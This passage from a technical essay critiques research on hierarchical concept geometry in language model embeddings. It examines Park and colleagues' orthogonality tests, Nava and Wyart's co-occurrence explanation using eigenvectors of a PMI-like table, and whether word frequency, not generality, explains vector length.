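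In the shuffled vocabulary, siblings have cosines near zero, while parents and their children (and grandchildren) remain similar. Overlapping lists alone produce that remaining similarity, so the similarity between parent and child in the trained model is weak evidence. The similarity between siblings is better evidence, because siblings mostly have no words in common. (They can share some. WordNet lists dogs under both canines and domestic animals, for example.)

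Park and colleagues present the comparison visually, and a heatmap can exaggerate how alike the individual words are. If the words in a category of 100 mammals have an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, the words in a category of 100 birds do too, and a mammal and a bird have an average cosine of 0.05, then the cosine between the two category means is about 0.46. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each word and keeps what the words have in common, so a weak tendency across thousands of word pairs becomes a strong resemblance between two concept vectors. The tendency is still real, and a shuffled vocabulary does not have it.

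### A randomly chosen parent

The main test measures the cosine between (child − parent) and parent, which should be zero under the orthogonality claim, relation (a) of Theorem 8. For the noun categories in Gemma, the cosine is close to zero, but it is far from zero when a randomly chosen category replaces the parent. Park and colleagues infer that the orthogonality is not merely a by-product of high dimension.

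The inference is correct, since independent random vectors fail relation (a) too. But for the same reason, the failure of a random parent does not require any semantics. Suppose the child's list has s words, the random parent's list has m words, and all of them have independent random vectors with squared length d. The two means are nearly orthogonal, with squared lengths d/s and d/m. Then

(child − parent) · parent ≈ −d/m

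and dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of

−√(s / (s + m))

This baseline is −0.71 when the two lists are the same size. It is −0.30 for a child with 50 words and a random parent with 500, and −0.95 when those sizes are swapped. So it would be well below zero even in a model that had learned nothing.

Trained concept vectors for unrelated categories are also roughly orthogonal, so the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference is about −|parent| / √(|parent|² + |child|²), which is always negative. The random-parent control therefore shows that a child's vector has a relation to its parent's vector that it does not have to other vectors. Overlapping word lists would produce that relation with or without a taxonomy, and on the full lists the cosine does stay close to zero when Park and colleagues shuffle the vocabulary.

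A more demanding control would keep the set inclusion but remove the "is-a" link, for instance by pairing mammal with a made-up parent that contains all the mammals plus an equal number of random words. Relation (a) would still hold for shuffled vectors, but for trained vectors the cosine would be well above zero. With 100 mammals that have an average cosine of 0.1 with one another and 100 random words, it comes to about +0.83, because the mammals dominate the made-up parent's mean. A real parent whose cosine stays near zero on full lists therefore differs from an arbitrary superset of the child's words, and the published random-parent control does not show this.

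### Separate samples for parent and child

To separate the effect of the taxonomy from that of set inclusion, Park and colleagues draw a 70% sample of words independently for each category, so "dog" may be in the sample for mammal but not in the one for animal. The cosine stays close to zero with the real vocabulary but moves to about −0.2 with the shuffled one. They call this value highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space and conclude that the orthogonality reflects semantic structure.

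It is true that −0.2 is about nine standard deviations from zero for two random directions in Gemma. But the directions here are not two independent ones, and the sampling itself pushes the cosine below zero. The scores defined above make this easy to see. For plain means, the following identity is exact:

cos(child − parent, parent) = (average score of the child's words − 1) × |parent| / |child − parent|

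Each word in the child's sample is scored on the parent's vector, and the scores are averaged. When both lists are complete, all of the child's words helped to form the parent's vector. In a shuffled vocabulary such words score about 1 each, so the cosine is about zero. When the samples are independent, only about 70% of the child's words are in the parent's sample. Those still score about 1, but the other 30% are held out and score about 0 with shuffled vectors. The average is therefore about 0.7, and the bracket is about −0.3.

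It remains to work out the two lengths. For random vectors and a parent list that is r times as long as the child's, the ratio of |parent| to |child − parent| is 1/√(r − 0.4), so the expected cosine is

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

This gives −0.24 when the parent's list is twice as long as the child's, −0.2 when it is about 2.7 times as long, and −0.10 when it is ten times as long. The value that Park and colleagues report for the shuffled vocabulary is therefore roughly what we would expect by chance.

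| Parent's list relative to child's | Full lists | Independent 70% samples | Unrelated parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0 | −0.29 | −0.63 |
| 2 times as long | 0 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| 4 times as long | 0 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| 10 times as long | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

All the values in the table are expectations for random vectors. The number of dimensions cancels out, so the displacement should be about as large in LLaMA-3-8B as in Gemma-2B, although LLaMA's vectors have twice as many dimensions. Only the scatter around it should be smaller, about 0.016 in LLaMA compared with 0.022 in Gemma.

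Relation (d), which concerns successive steps down the tree, behaves similarly. If each list is twice as long as the one below it, independent samples of random vectors give an expected cosine of about −0.27. Park and colleagues report that the cosines fall well below zero for the shuffled vocabulary and stay close to zero for the real one. The verb results follow the same pattern on a smaller set, with only about 200 of the 364 verb categories in the test of relation (a) and about 100 in the test of (d).

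### What the real vectors have that the shuffled ones lack

The calculation also shows why the orthogonality remains for the real vocabulary after the split. If held-out mammals score h on the animal vector, the bracket becomes −0.3 × (1 − h). Setting h = 0 gives the shuffled case, and as h approaches 1, the bracket and the cosine approach zero. So the result for independent samples largely follows from the earlier result on held-out words, and the two should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

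If a parent list has 100 words, a child list has 50 of them, and pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.1, then with independent 70% samples the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference is about −0.08, against −0.24 for random vectors. The child in this example has no refinement of its own, so it is like an arbitrary half of the parent's list. Adding a refinement that all the child's words share, as large as the component they share with the rest of the list, brings the cosine to about −0.03. Sampling lowers the dot product by a similar amount in each case, but this has less effect on the cosine when the vectors are longer.

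Surviving the split thus shows that the words in a category share a component that is large compared with the sampling noise in the category's mean. High-dimensional geometry does not guarantee this, so it is a finding about the trained model, but I would not call it evidence of a hierarchy because it concerns one category at a time.

The split test does add the requirement that subcategories score alike on the parent's vector. If the held-out words of a category averaged 1 but the mammals among them scored 1.5 and the reptiles 0.5, relation (a) would fail for both children, with a positive cosine for mammals and a negative one for reptiles. Cosines near zero for individual children mean that the requirement is met.

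The estimator makes this outcome more likely. Park and colleagues turn a category's mean away from the directions in which its words vary, and the differences between mammals and reptiles are among those directions. So among vectors that separate animals from other words, the method tends to produce one on which mammals and reptiles score about the same. Equal scores for the child categories are therefore partly a result of the method, though not of overfitting, because the vector also works on held-out words.

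### Would any coherent grouping pass?

WordNet's categories are coherent in many ways. Mammals are biologically similar, and the words for them also take similar verbs and appear in the same kinds of text. Shuffling the vocabulary removes all of these regularities, so it cannot show which of them the model uses. A better comparison would be a grouping that is coherent but not taxonomic.

A made-up category shows how little relation (a) demands. Let "mammal-or-tool" contain 100 mammals and 100 tools. Suppose that the mammals share a component, that the tools share another component of the same size, and that the two are orthogonal because mammals and tools have nothing to do with each other. Write c for the mean of the mammals and o for the mean of the tools. The parent's mean is (c + o)/2, the step from parent to child is (c − o)/2, and

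(c + o)/2 · (c − o)/2 = (|c|² − |o|²)/4 = 0

because c and o have the same length. Mammal-or-tool therefore satisfies relation (a) as well as animal does. Its held-out words also score close to 1. With an average cosine of 0.1 inside each half, independent 70% samples give a cosine of about −0.03, which is hard to tell from zero.

The example depends on the two halves being equally large and equally coherent. With 100 mammals and 300 tools, the plain mean would be closer to the tools, and relation (a) would fail for mammals, with a cosine of about −0.45. Park and colleagues' estimator should reduce this effect, because the combined list varies most along the line from mammals to tools, but the size of the reduction depends on the amount of shrinkage.

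Mammal-or-tool would fail the sibling comparison, because the vectors for mammal and tool would have a cosine near zero. Of the paper's tests, sibling similarity therefore comes closest to testing the tree itself, but it shows only that categories under the same parent have something in common. Topic groupings, such as cooking words divided into utensils, ingredients and methods, might well produce similar subgroups too, and the published controls do not include any. Nava and Wyart get cosines near zero in the split test from vectors that encode only a co-occurrence pattern, so the common component need not come from anything specific to "is-a" relations.

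### The intervention table

Park and colleagues report three steering tests, including the one from plant to animal. Each test adds the normalised difference between two parent vectors to the model's state. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds for pairs of words from the two parents and for pairs from two children.

| Steering direction | Change between the parents' words | Child pair | Change between the children's words |
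|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The changes are the same for every text, so one can calculate the whole table, including its apparently successful averages, from the unembeddings without running the model. The parents' column is an especially weak test. If the concept vectors are plain means, the average change between the parents' words equals the distance between the two concept vectors, which has to be positive for any two lists, even nonsense lists. Only its size is informative. The 14.42 for scientists and contestants is clearly above the 9 or so expected from random lists of the minimum length, and the 9.83 for fluids and solids is slightly above it. The 5.13 for plants and animals is what two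 random lists of about 156 words each would produce.

The averages for the children are near zero, as they would be for nested lists of random words. Whitening makes the vocabulary's variance equal to 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random tokens' scores along any direction has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The reported standard deviations for the children are similar, between 1.14 and 1.54, so mammal and reptile words are spread along the plant-to-animal direction almost as widely as random tokens are.

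Under the definition, steering from plant to animal should leave the odds between any mammal and any reptile unchanged. At this strength, however, it typically changes the log-odds for a given mammal–reptile pair by 1.22, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4. These shifts cancel only on average. The same step has a much larger effect on its target, multiplying the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. With a weaker push that raises those odds tenfold, the odds for a mammal–reptile pair still typically shift by a factor of about 1.7.

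Log-odds between two words also don't show what happens to any other word. Suppose a model gives "dog" and "fern" a probability of 0.1% each and some third word 99.8%. Steering raises the log-odds of "dog" over "fern" by 5.13. If the third word keeps its odds against "fern", the probability of "dog" rises to about 14.5%. If steering boosts the third word as much as it boosts "dog", the probability of "dog" stays at about 0.1%. The intervention table would show 5.13 in both cases.

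Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper have since made this objection to their own method. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) write that probabilities can vary a lot while particular logit differences stay fixed. They measure changes in the full output distribution instead. In Gemma-3-4B, they steer the text "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" from base verbs towards third-person forms. Ordinary steering, which adds the concept direction, eventually favours the third-person forms, but along the way much of the probability goes to unrelated tokens such as "to". Their alternative, dual steering, moves the model's average output vector (the mean of the unembeddings, weighted by their current probabilities) along the concept direction. The probability then passes more directly from "maintain" and "operate" to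 "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering preserved the rest of the distribution better on all three of their measures, although ordinary steering sometimes did well too.

The newer work also changes what counts as orthogonal. The 2025 inner product came from a covariance matrix that weighted every token in the vocabulary equally. The 2026 analysis uses the covariance of the unembeddings under the model's current output probabilities, which differs for every text, and Park and colleagues argue that no flat geometry can capture the semantic structure of the space. Two directions that are orthogonal after whitening may not be orthogonal in this local geometry, depending on the text. The concepts named for Gemma are verb forms and the switch from English to French, none of which is an "is-a" category, so the experiments do not show whether steering towards animal changes the balance between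 mammals and reptiles in the model's output.

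## Can word co-occurrence alone produce the tree?

Tests on shuffled vectors cannot show whether meaning or co-occurrence produced the geometry. Nava and Wyart therefore run similar tests on vectors built from co-occurrence alone, and explain mathematically why counts of nearby words should produce a tree.

### From counts to vectors

Take every pair of words that appear within, say, 16 words of each other in a large body of text. Let P(i, j) be the share of those pairs that consist of words i and j, and let P(i) be the sum of P(i, j) over all j, which measures how common word i is. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P(i, j) would be about P(i)P(j). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from that:

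PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

PMI is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, and log 3, or 1.10, for a pair that co-occurs three times as often.

Word2vec trains its vectors so that words from the same stretch of text have a high dot product and randomly chosen pairs have a low one. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that this amounts to compressing a table of PMI values. As Nava and Wyart summarise it, the dot product of word i's vector and context word j's vector at the optimum approximates PMI(i, j) − log k, where k is the number of random pairs used in training for each real pair.

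Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close relative of this problem exactly. They replaced word2vec's training objective with an approximation, found that it behaves very much like the original in practice, and derived the final vectors from the statistics of the text and the training settings. The table that these vectors compress, M*, is a bounded version of PMI:

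M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

M* is 1 for a pair of words that co-occurs three times as often as chance would predict, −1 for a pair that co-occurs a third as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs, where PMI would be minus infinity. Near zero, the two measures are approximately equal.

The vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of weights, one per word, that multiplication by M* stretches without otherwise changing, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embedding:

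coordinate of word i = (weight of word i in the eigenvector) × √eigenvalue

An embedding with 2,048 coordinates uses the 2,048 eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues. If it used every eigenvector, and no eigenvalue were negative, the dot product of two word vectors would equal their entry in M*. Nava and Wyart can therefore calculate their "word2vec" vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M* instead of training them with the word2vec program.

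Co-occurrence tables from real text have negative eigenvalues, which no arrangement of points can reproduce. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found about as many negative as positive eigenvalues in a table from Wikipedia. Nava and Wyart discard the negative part and check that the positive part still shows the relationship with tree distance that their theory depends on.

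### Co-occurrence and tree distance

Nava and Wyart count co-occurrences in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. Before counting, they delete every word that WordNet does not list as a noun, so their 16-word window covers a longer stretch of the original text. Pairs that are closer together get more weight. They then keep the 17,566 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and apply a filter that ties each word to one sense, which leaves 11,735 words.

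For each tree distance from 0 to 6, they sample 5,000 pairs and average M*. The average is positive at short distances and falls roughly exponentially, and they fit the curve

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

Each extra link multiplies the value by 0.29. Converting the values back into co-occurrence rates shows how quickly the signal fades.

| Tree distance | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
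|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The examples show where a pair falls on the curve. The rates come from the curve, not from counts of those words. The entry at distance 0 reflects how often a word recurs near itself. Beyond two links, words co-occur only slightly more often than chance.

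Nava and Wyart group pairs by the depth of their nearest shared ancestor (animal for bird and fish, organism for bird and tree) and find that M* still falls with distance inside each group, so the specificity of that ancestor does not fully explain the decline. However, the curve shows averages, and the mean of 5,000 pairs can be very precise even if individual pairs vary widely. A smooth curve therefore does not show that tree distance predicts the co-occurrence of a given pair of words. The theory ignores this variation and treats M* as a function of distance alone.

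### The seven-word tree

The organism tree is small enough to work through by hand. Nava and Wyart draw its eigenvectors as coloured diagrams. The eigenvalues and weights below follow from their fitted curve but are not in their paper. To get them, fill a 7 × 7 table with f(d) for every pair of words. If the words co-occurred only at chance rates, all entries off the diagonal would be 0 and all seven eigenvalues would be 1.967. With the tree they are as follows:

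| Eigenvalue | Pattern of weights | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | organism 0.48; plant and animal 0.47; the other four 0.28 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | plant 0.45; flower and tree 0.39; animal −0.45; bird and fish −0.39; organism 0 | Plants from animals |
| 1.80 | flower 0.71; tree −0.71; the rest 0 | Flower from tree |
| 1.80 | bird 0.71; fish −0.71; the rest 0 | Bird from fish |
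| 1.73 | organism −0.72; plant and animal −0.05; the other four 0.35 | The top of the tree from the bottom |
| 1.20 | plant 0.55; flower and tree −0.32; animal −0.55; bird and fish 0.32; organism 0 | Each branch's general word from its specific words, with opposite signs in the two branches |
| 1.06 | organism −0.50; plant and animal 0.53; the other four −0.22 | The middle level from the other two |

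The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones because it gives each word more relatives on its own side. To measure the strength of a split, we add each word's table entries with the words on its own side, subtract its entries with the words on the other side, and average the results over all the words in the split. In the split between flower and tree, each word's entry is 1.967 with itself and 0.166 with the other word, so the strength is 1.80.

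To split plants from animals, we add each word's values with its own group and subtract its values with the other group. Flower has 1.967 with itself, 0.572 with plant and 0.166 with tree. Subtracting 0.048 for animal and 0.014 each for bird and fish gives 2.63. The same sum for plant is 2.85. The average over the six words is 2.70, and adjusting the weights raises it slightly, to 2.71.

The two sibling splits have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is an equally good eigenvector. Their eigenvalue is also only 0.07 above that of the pattern separating the top of the tree from the bottom. Nava and Wyart rely on a standard theorem that noise leaves a group of eigenvectors nearly intact if it is small compared with the gap to the next eigenvalue. The plant–animal split has a gap of about 0.76 above it and 0.91 below. But changing a single entry by 0.07, so that flower and tree co-occur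 at 1.27 times chance instead of 1.18, is a change as large as the gap below the sibling splits. We should therefore expect real data to reproduce the broad division much more reliably than the fine ones.

In the idealised layout with perpendicular steps, squared distance is proportional to tree distance. Here it is 2.79 for one link, 3.60 for two, 3.84 for three and 3.91 for four, so the order is right but "bird" is barely further from "tree" than from "fish". All seven vectors have the same length, 1.40, because every word has the same entry with itself. However, "organism" is 1.17 from the average of the seven, "plant" and "animal" are 1.15 from it, and the four specific words are 1.27 from it. General words are therefore slightly nearer the middle of the group, even though the calculation contains no word frequencies.

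### Why broad splits come first in larger trees

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems for full binary trees, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. Both theorems assume that M* depends only on tree distance.

According to Theorem 1, some eigenvectors give equal weight to all words at the same depth, like the patterns with eigenvalues 3.47, 1.73 and 1.06 above. Every other eigenvector is zero outside the subtree of one branching point and takes opposite values on the two sides of that branch. This follows from the tree's symmetry. Exchanging everything under animal with everything under plant changes no tree distance, so it leaves M* unchanged. Multiplying M* by a pattern that takes opposite values on the two sides therefore gives another such pattern, and the contributions from the two sides cancel outside the subtree.

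Theorem 2 concerns the order of the eigenvalues when f is positive and decreasing. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern whose weights are all positive. At each branching point, the leading eigenvector is positive on one subtree and negative on the other. The leading eigenvalue there is at least as large as the leading eigenvalue at any branching point lower in the tree.

The proof of this ordering compares two small matrices, for a short subtree and a taller one. Adding a level to the subtree leaves the existing entries unchanged, so the short subtree's matrix is the upper-left corner of the taller one's. Extending a symmetric matrix in this way cannot lower its largest eigenvalue.

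That step does not use the assumption that f decreases. Broad splits would come before narrow ones even if distant words co-occurred more often than close ones, although the splits might no longer be clean. The order of the eigenvalues is therefore weak evidence that language follows the taxonomy. Checking whether the words on each side of a split share a sign is a better test.

The theorems also do not depend on the meaning of "is-a". They would apply equally to a country divided into regions and towns, as long as co-occurrence fell with distance along the branches. They extend to trees in which all words at the same depth have the same number of children, but hold only approximately for irregular trees such as WordNet.

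### Testing the prediction on real vectors

Since the theorems concern regular trees, Nava and Wyart pick regular trees out of WordNet. They start with a word such as "organism" or "cognition", choose two of its subcategories, then two subcategories of each of those, and repeat once more, which gives 15 words. They sample up to 5,000 such trees for each starting word, with every valid tree equally likely. For each tree, they compare the table predicted by f(d) with the table of dot products between the real vectors.

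Because equal eigenvalues make individual eigenvectors arbitrary, they compare groups of them. Let U hold the k leading eigenvectors of the real table and V the k leading eigenvectors of the predicted one. The alignment is

g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

where the double bars mean the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if both groups span the same space and k/15 on average if one of them is random. Nava and Wyart add up the excess g(k) − k/15 for k from 1 to 15 to get a single "alignment area" per tree. A perfect match has an area of 7, and a random one averages 0.

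The published results are curves, not tables of numbers. For trees under "organism" and "cognition", both the vectors built from Wikipedia counts and Gemma-2B's whitened unembeddings align with the prediction substantially better than shuffled vectors do. The same holds in a summary of all 21 starting words that have trees of this depth. With trees of only seven words, 144 starting words qualify, and the area stays above a baseline for most of them. Gemma's unembeddings also beat the baselines without whitening. Hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B do too, but their alignment is much weaker.

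Part of this alignment could arise without any branches. Any 15 loosely related words will have a leading eigenvector with all positive weights, much like the predicted one. A set of vectors that matched only that eigenvector and was otherwise random would have an alignment area of about 2.0 out of 7. The shuffled vocabulary does not control for this, because it replaces the 15 related words with 15 unrelated ones.

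Nava and Wyart use a stricter control that keeps the 15 vectors of a tree but permutes their positions in it. The words are as related as before, but "bird" may sit where "plant" belongs. Real trees also beat this control, so the arrangement within the tree matters.

Like Park and colleagues' controls, though, this control cannot distinguish a taxonomy from topics. Articles about gardens mention both flowers and trees, and articles about wildlife mention both birds and fish, so vectors that encoded only these topics would also score better than a random permutation.

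How well the curve fits matters little to these tests. Nava and Wyart repeat them with f(d) = 1.967 · (1 + d)^(−2.153) and still find alignment above the baselines. At a distance of four links, this curve gives 0.062, more than four times the 0.014 from the exponential curve. The alignment test is therefore insensitive to how strongly distant branches are related, which matters for judging whether the whole taxonomy is present or only its local neighbourhoods.

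The sampled trees also overlap. Every tree under "organism" contains that word, and many share most of their branches, so 5,000 trees amount to much less than 5,000 independent tests. The trees also came from only one model's unembeddings. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared the cosines among 20,000 tokens across models of different sizes. The patterns of cosines were very similar within the GPT-2 family and among the unembeddings of the Llama 3 family. They agreed much less within Gemma 2, the successor to the family that Nava and Wyart measured, so a result from one Gemma model may not hold for others.

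### Reproducing the right angles

Nava and Wyart also run the test that Park and colleagues consider their main evidence, the cosine between (child − parent) and parent. They fill a table with f(d) for the WordNet distances between their words, calculate vectors from it, and estimate concept vectors from separate 70% samples, as Park and colleagues did. For both Gemma and the calculated vectors, the cosines cluster near zero for true parents and move far from zero for random parents. They note that the calculated cosines are not exactly zero, even though the vectors contain no noise. In the calculated vectors, words left out of the estimate also score higher than random words, with more scatter than in Gemma.

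The individual word vectors do not show these right angles. In the seven-word tree, the cosine between (bird − animal) and animal is −0.60. Near-orthogonality appears only when each category's vector is an average over a list that includes its subcategories. With plain averages of complete lists, the cosine is −0.02 for animal under organism and −0.04 for bird under animal. Completely unrelated vectors averaged over the same lists would give exactly 0, so on complete lists co-occurrence does nothing to produce the pattern.

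Separate samples are a harder test, because unrelated vectors then give negative cosines. A calculation with plain averages shows that how much the fitted curve helps depends on the shape of the taxonomy. For a large category that divides in two at every level, the curve gives a cosine of about −0.15, compared with −0.24 for unrelated vectors, and held-out words score about 0.4 on average. For a category of 1,111 words that divides ten ways at each of three levels, the cosine is about −0.03, compared with −0.10 for unrelated vectors, and held-out words score about 0.7.

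Park and colleagues found held-out scores close to 1 in Gemma. The comparison is rough, because their estimator differs from a plain average and WordNet's categories are less regular than these. It suggests that average co-occurrence more clearly explains the direction of the effect than its full strength.

A more basic objection is that the calculated vectors are built from the WordNet tree, so it is not surprising that they contain a taxonomy. Wikipedia supplies only two numbers, 1.967 and 1.235, and everything else comes from WordNet. Any two words three links apart in the tree get the same dot product, whether or not they ever appear in the same article.

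A fair co-occurrence baseline would use the vectors that Nava and Wyart calculated from actual counts. They ran the alignment tests on those vectors but do not report the parent–child cosines. Their case therefore rests on three results: real co-occurrence falls with tree distance on average, vectors from real counts partly follow the predicted splits, and vectors from the idealised curve have nearly orthogonal parent–child steps.

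Their filter for ambiguous words may also make the tree look cleaner than it is. It gives each word a single place in WordNet but does not separate the co-occurrence counts by sense, so the counts for a word with two senses still combine the contexts of both. Nava and Wyart describe the representation of ambiguous words in context as an open problem.

### The same method for analogies and calendars

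Other papers make the co-occurrence account more plausible by using word counts to explain geometric patterns unrelated to taxonomies. Matthieu Wyart co-authored these papers too, so they are not independent confirmation.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, study why king − man + woman lands near queen. In their model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The co-occurrence ratio for a pair of words is then a product with one factor per attribute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the leading eigenvectors of the PMI table correspond to the attributes. Changing one attribute therefore moves a word by the same step wherever it starts, as the arithmetic requires.

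A taxonomy does not fit this model, because the model requires every combination of attributes, or at least a random selection of combinations, to be possible. The distinction between birds and fish, for example, applies to animals but not to flowers. Korchinski and colleagues list hierarchical attributes among the limits of their model and leave open whether co-occurrence alone could explain them.

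Karkada and colleagues study attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the time between them. The table of co-occurrences is therefore nearly unchanged when every month shifts forward by one, and its eigenvectors are waves around the year. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two coordinates place the months on a circle. The argument for trees has the same form, except that the table is unchanged when two branches are swapped, and the largest eigenvalues belong to the broadest splits. Karkada and colleagues describe the hierarchical geometry that Park and colleagues found as still unexplained, and Nava and Wyart's paper tries to explain it.

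In their most useful experiment for this question, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance and recalculated the vectors, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of the axes because of its other meaning.) The rest of the vocabulary still carries information about the order, because a word like "ski" appears more with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, while number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Korchinski and colleagues similarly report that analogies survive when they remove the co-occurrences of all the word pairs that exemplify them.

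If taxonomies behave the same way, the vectors for "bird" and "fish" could be close even if the two words never appeared together, since both appear with words such as "species" and "habitat". Showing that two related words rarely co-occur would then not rule out co-occurrence as the explanation, because the vectors would depend on the whole table of co-occurrence counts.

### Park and colleagues' functional reading

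Park and colleagues derive the right angles from a requirement on steering. Nava and Wyart get nearly the same angles without that requirement, starting from the text that the vectors summarise. They conclude that the geometry may be useful for function but "is not driven by it".

This conclusion is stronger than their evidence. If co-occurrence can produce the pattern, we would expect to see it whether or not a language model has a mechanism specific to hierarchy, so the pattern is not evidence for one. But a model could still have such a mechanism, and its training on longer contexts could still add to the geometry. Their results support the weaker claim in their abstract, that hierarchical geometry "need not reflect" such a mechanism.

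The inference from word2vec to Gemma also relies on resemblance. Nava and Wyart prove theorems about the eigenvectors of a count table, and they describe extending this work to the training of transformers, the networks behind current language models, as a challenge for the field. Other work gives reasons to expect some carry-over. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes concepts in next-token prediction as emerging from the principal components of the training data's statistics. But Gemma's unembeddings would pass the same tests if it had learned the same geometry from information richer than co-occurrence.

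The two accounts are also less opposed than they look. Word2vec and Gemma both use dot products to score which words belong with which contexts, so vectors that help with prediction in one will tend to resemble those that help in the other. Park and colleagues' theorem does not cover how training produces the vectors. But the theorem requires a cosine of exactly zero, so its defenders must attribute every departure to error in the estimate or in the model. Under the co-occurrence account, small departures are expected even with perfect data.

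Counts of neighbouring words also don't record which word in a pair is the parent, as a learned taxonomy should. M* has the same entry for (bird, animal) as for (animal, bird), and "all birds are animals" adds as much to it as "all animals are birds", although only the first is true. The seven-word tree partly shows which words are general, but only through their positions among the other words.

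## Is distance from the centre a sign of generality or of word frequency?

If general words lie nearer the centre of the space than specific ones, comparing the distances of two words in an "is-a" pair shows which is the parent. Counts of neighbouring words do not record this. But word frequency could also explain why general words lie nearer the centre.

### Where frequency sits in the vectors

Language models store word frequency along a single direction in their unembeddings. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a vector whose dot products with the unembeddings, after a softmax, approximate how often each token occurs in a large text collection. They fitted it by least squares to the log frequencies of the most common 70% of tokens, and the fit works in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. On their error scale, 0 is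 an exact match and 1 is no better than giving every token the same probability. In Pythia, which has public intermediate checkpoints, the error starts near 1 and falls by a factor of ten within a few hundred training steps, so training creates this direction. The error measure weights tokens by how often they occur, so it is a weaker test for rare nouns like "flounder" than for common words like "the".

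Frequency also shapes the directions in which the vectors spread most. In every model Liu and colleagues examined, the unembeddings form a gradient from rare tokens to common ones when plotted on their first two principal components (the two directions of greatest spread). *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that common tokens depend most on the directions with the largest and smallest singular values. Liu and colleagues argue that the gradient is useful because the model falls back on word frequency when the context provides little information, whereas older work on word vectors treated similar gradients as a defect to remove.

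Whitening preserves information about word frequency, since any linear formula that predicts frequency from the raw vectors has an equivalent that predicts it equally well from the whitened ones. But whitening limits how much frequency can contribute to a vector's length, because each direction then supplies only one of the 2,048 units of variance in Gemma-2B.

That small share can still affect the cosine between two categories, because averaging cancels most other components. Suppose frequency occupies one whitened direction and the words in two unrelated categories lie, on average, one standard deviation from the vocabulary's mean along it, on the same side. With 500 words in each category and otherwise random vectors, each category's mean has a squared length of about 4.1 from noise and 1 from frequency, so the cosine between the means is about 1/5.1, or 0.20. With 100 words in each category,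 it would be only 0.05.

Frequency also affects hidden states, to a degree that depends on context. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the final state lies along the frequency direction in 200 Wikipedia passages. The share is high at the start of a passage, falls as the text accumulates, and jumps back up where they spliced in a different article. Researchers who feed a model a single word or a very short prompt therefore measure the final state where frequency influences it most.

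### Length and the centre claim

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots the lengths of token vectors in OLMo-1B, an open model, after 10,000 training steps against each token's count in a sample of English. The output vectors get longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then get shorter. When the model has a separate input embedding matrix, the input vectors have hardly changed from their starting lengths at this stage. Older findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors therefore need not hold for ordinary nouns, or for both of a model's matrices.

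The best-known evidence for the centre claim comes from *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Menglin Yang, Ram Samarth B B and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a training method called HypLoRA. The paper compared the lengths of token embeddings in four groups. The table leaves out the group of question and quantity words, such as "how" and "many".

| Model | Function words ("to", "and", "is") | Category nouns ("animal", "fruit", "color") | Specific words ("dog", "apple", "purple") |
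|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3.160 | 3.765 | 3.998 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.951 | 1.325 | 1.364 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.353 | 0.499 | 0.569 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.027 | 1.494 | 1.501 |

Lengths increase from function words to category nouns to specific words in every model, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this order reflects the hierarchy of language. But function words are not hypernyms of anything, and most of the increase is between them and the category nouns. Only the increase from category nouns to specific words bears on a taxonomy, and it is 14% in LLaMA3-8B, 6% in Gemma-7B, 3% in LLaMA-7B and 0.5% in LLaMA-13B. The category group has only five words, and the specific group includes "380", "480" and "medium".

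The category nouns are also two to three times as frequent as the specific words, so the remaining step could come from frequency. These frequencies are a poor guide to the models' training data, because Yang and colleagues counted tokens in sets of arithmetic problems. They describe the relation between frequency and length as correlational, not causal.

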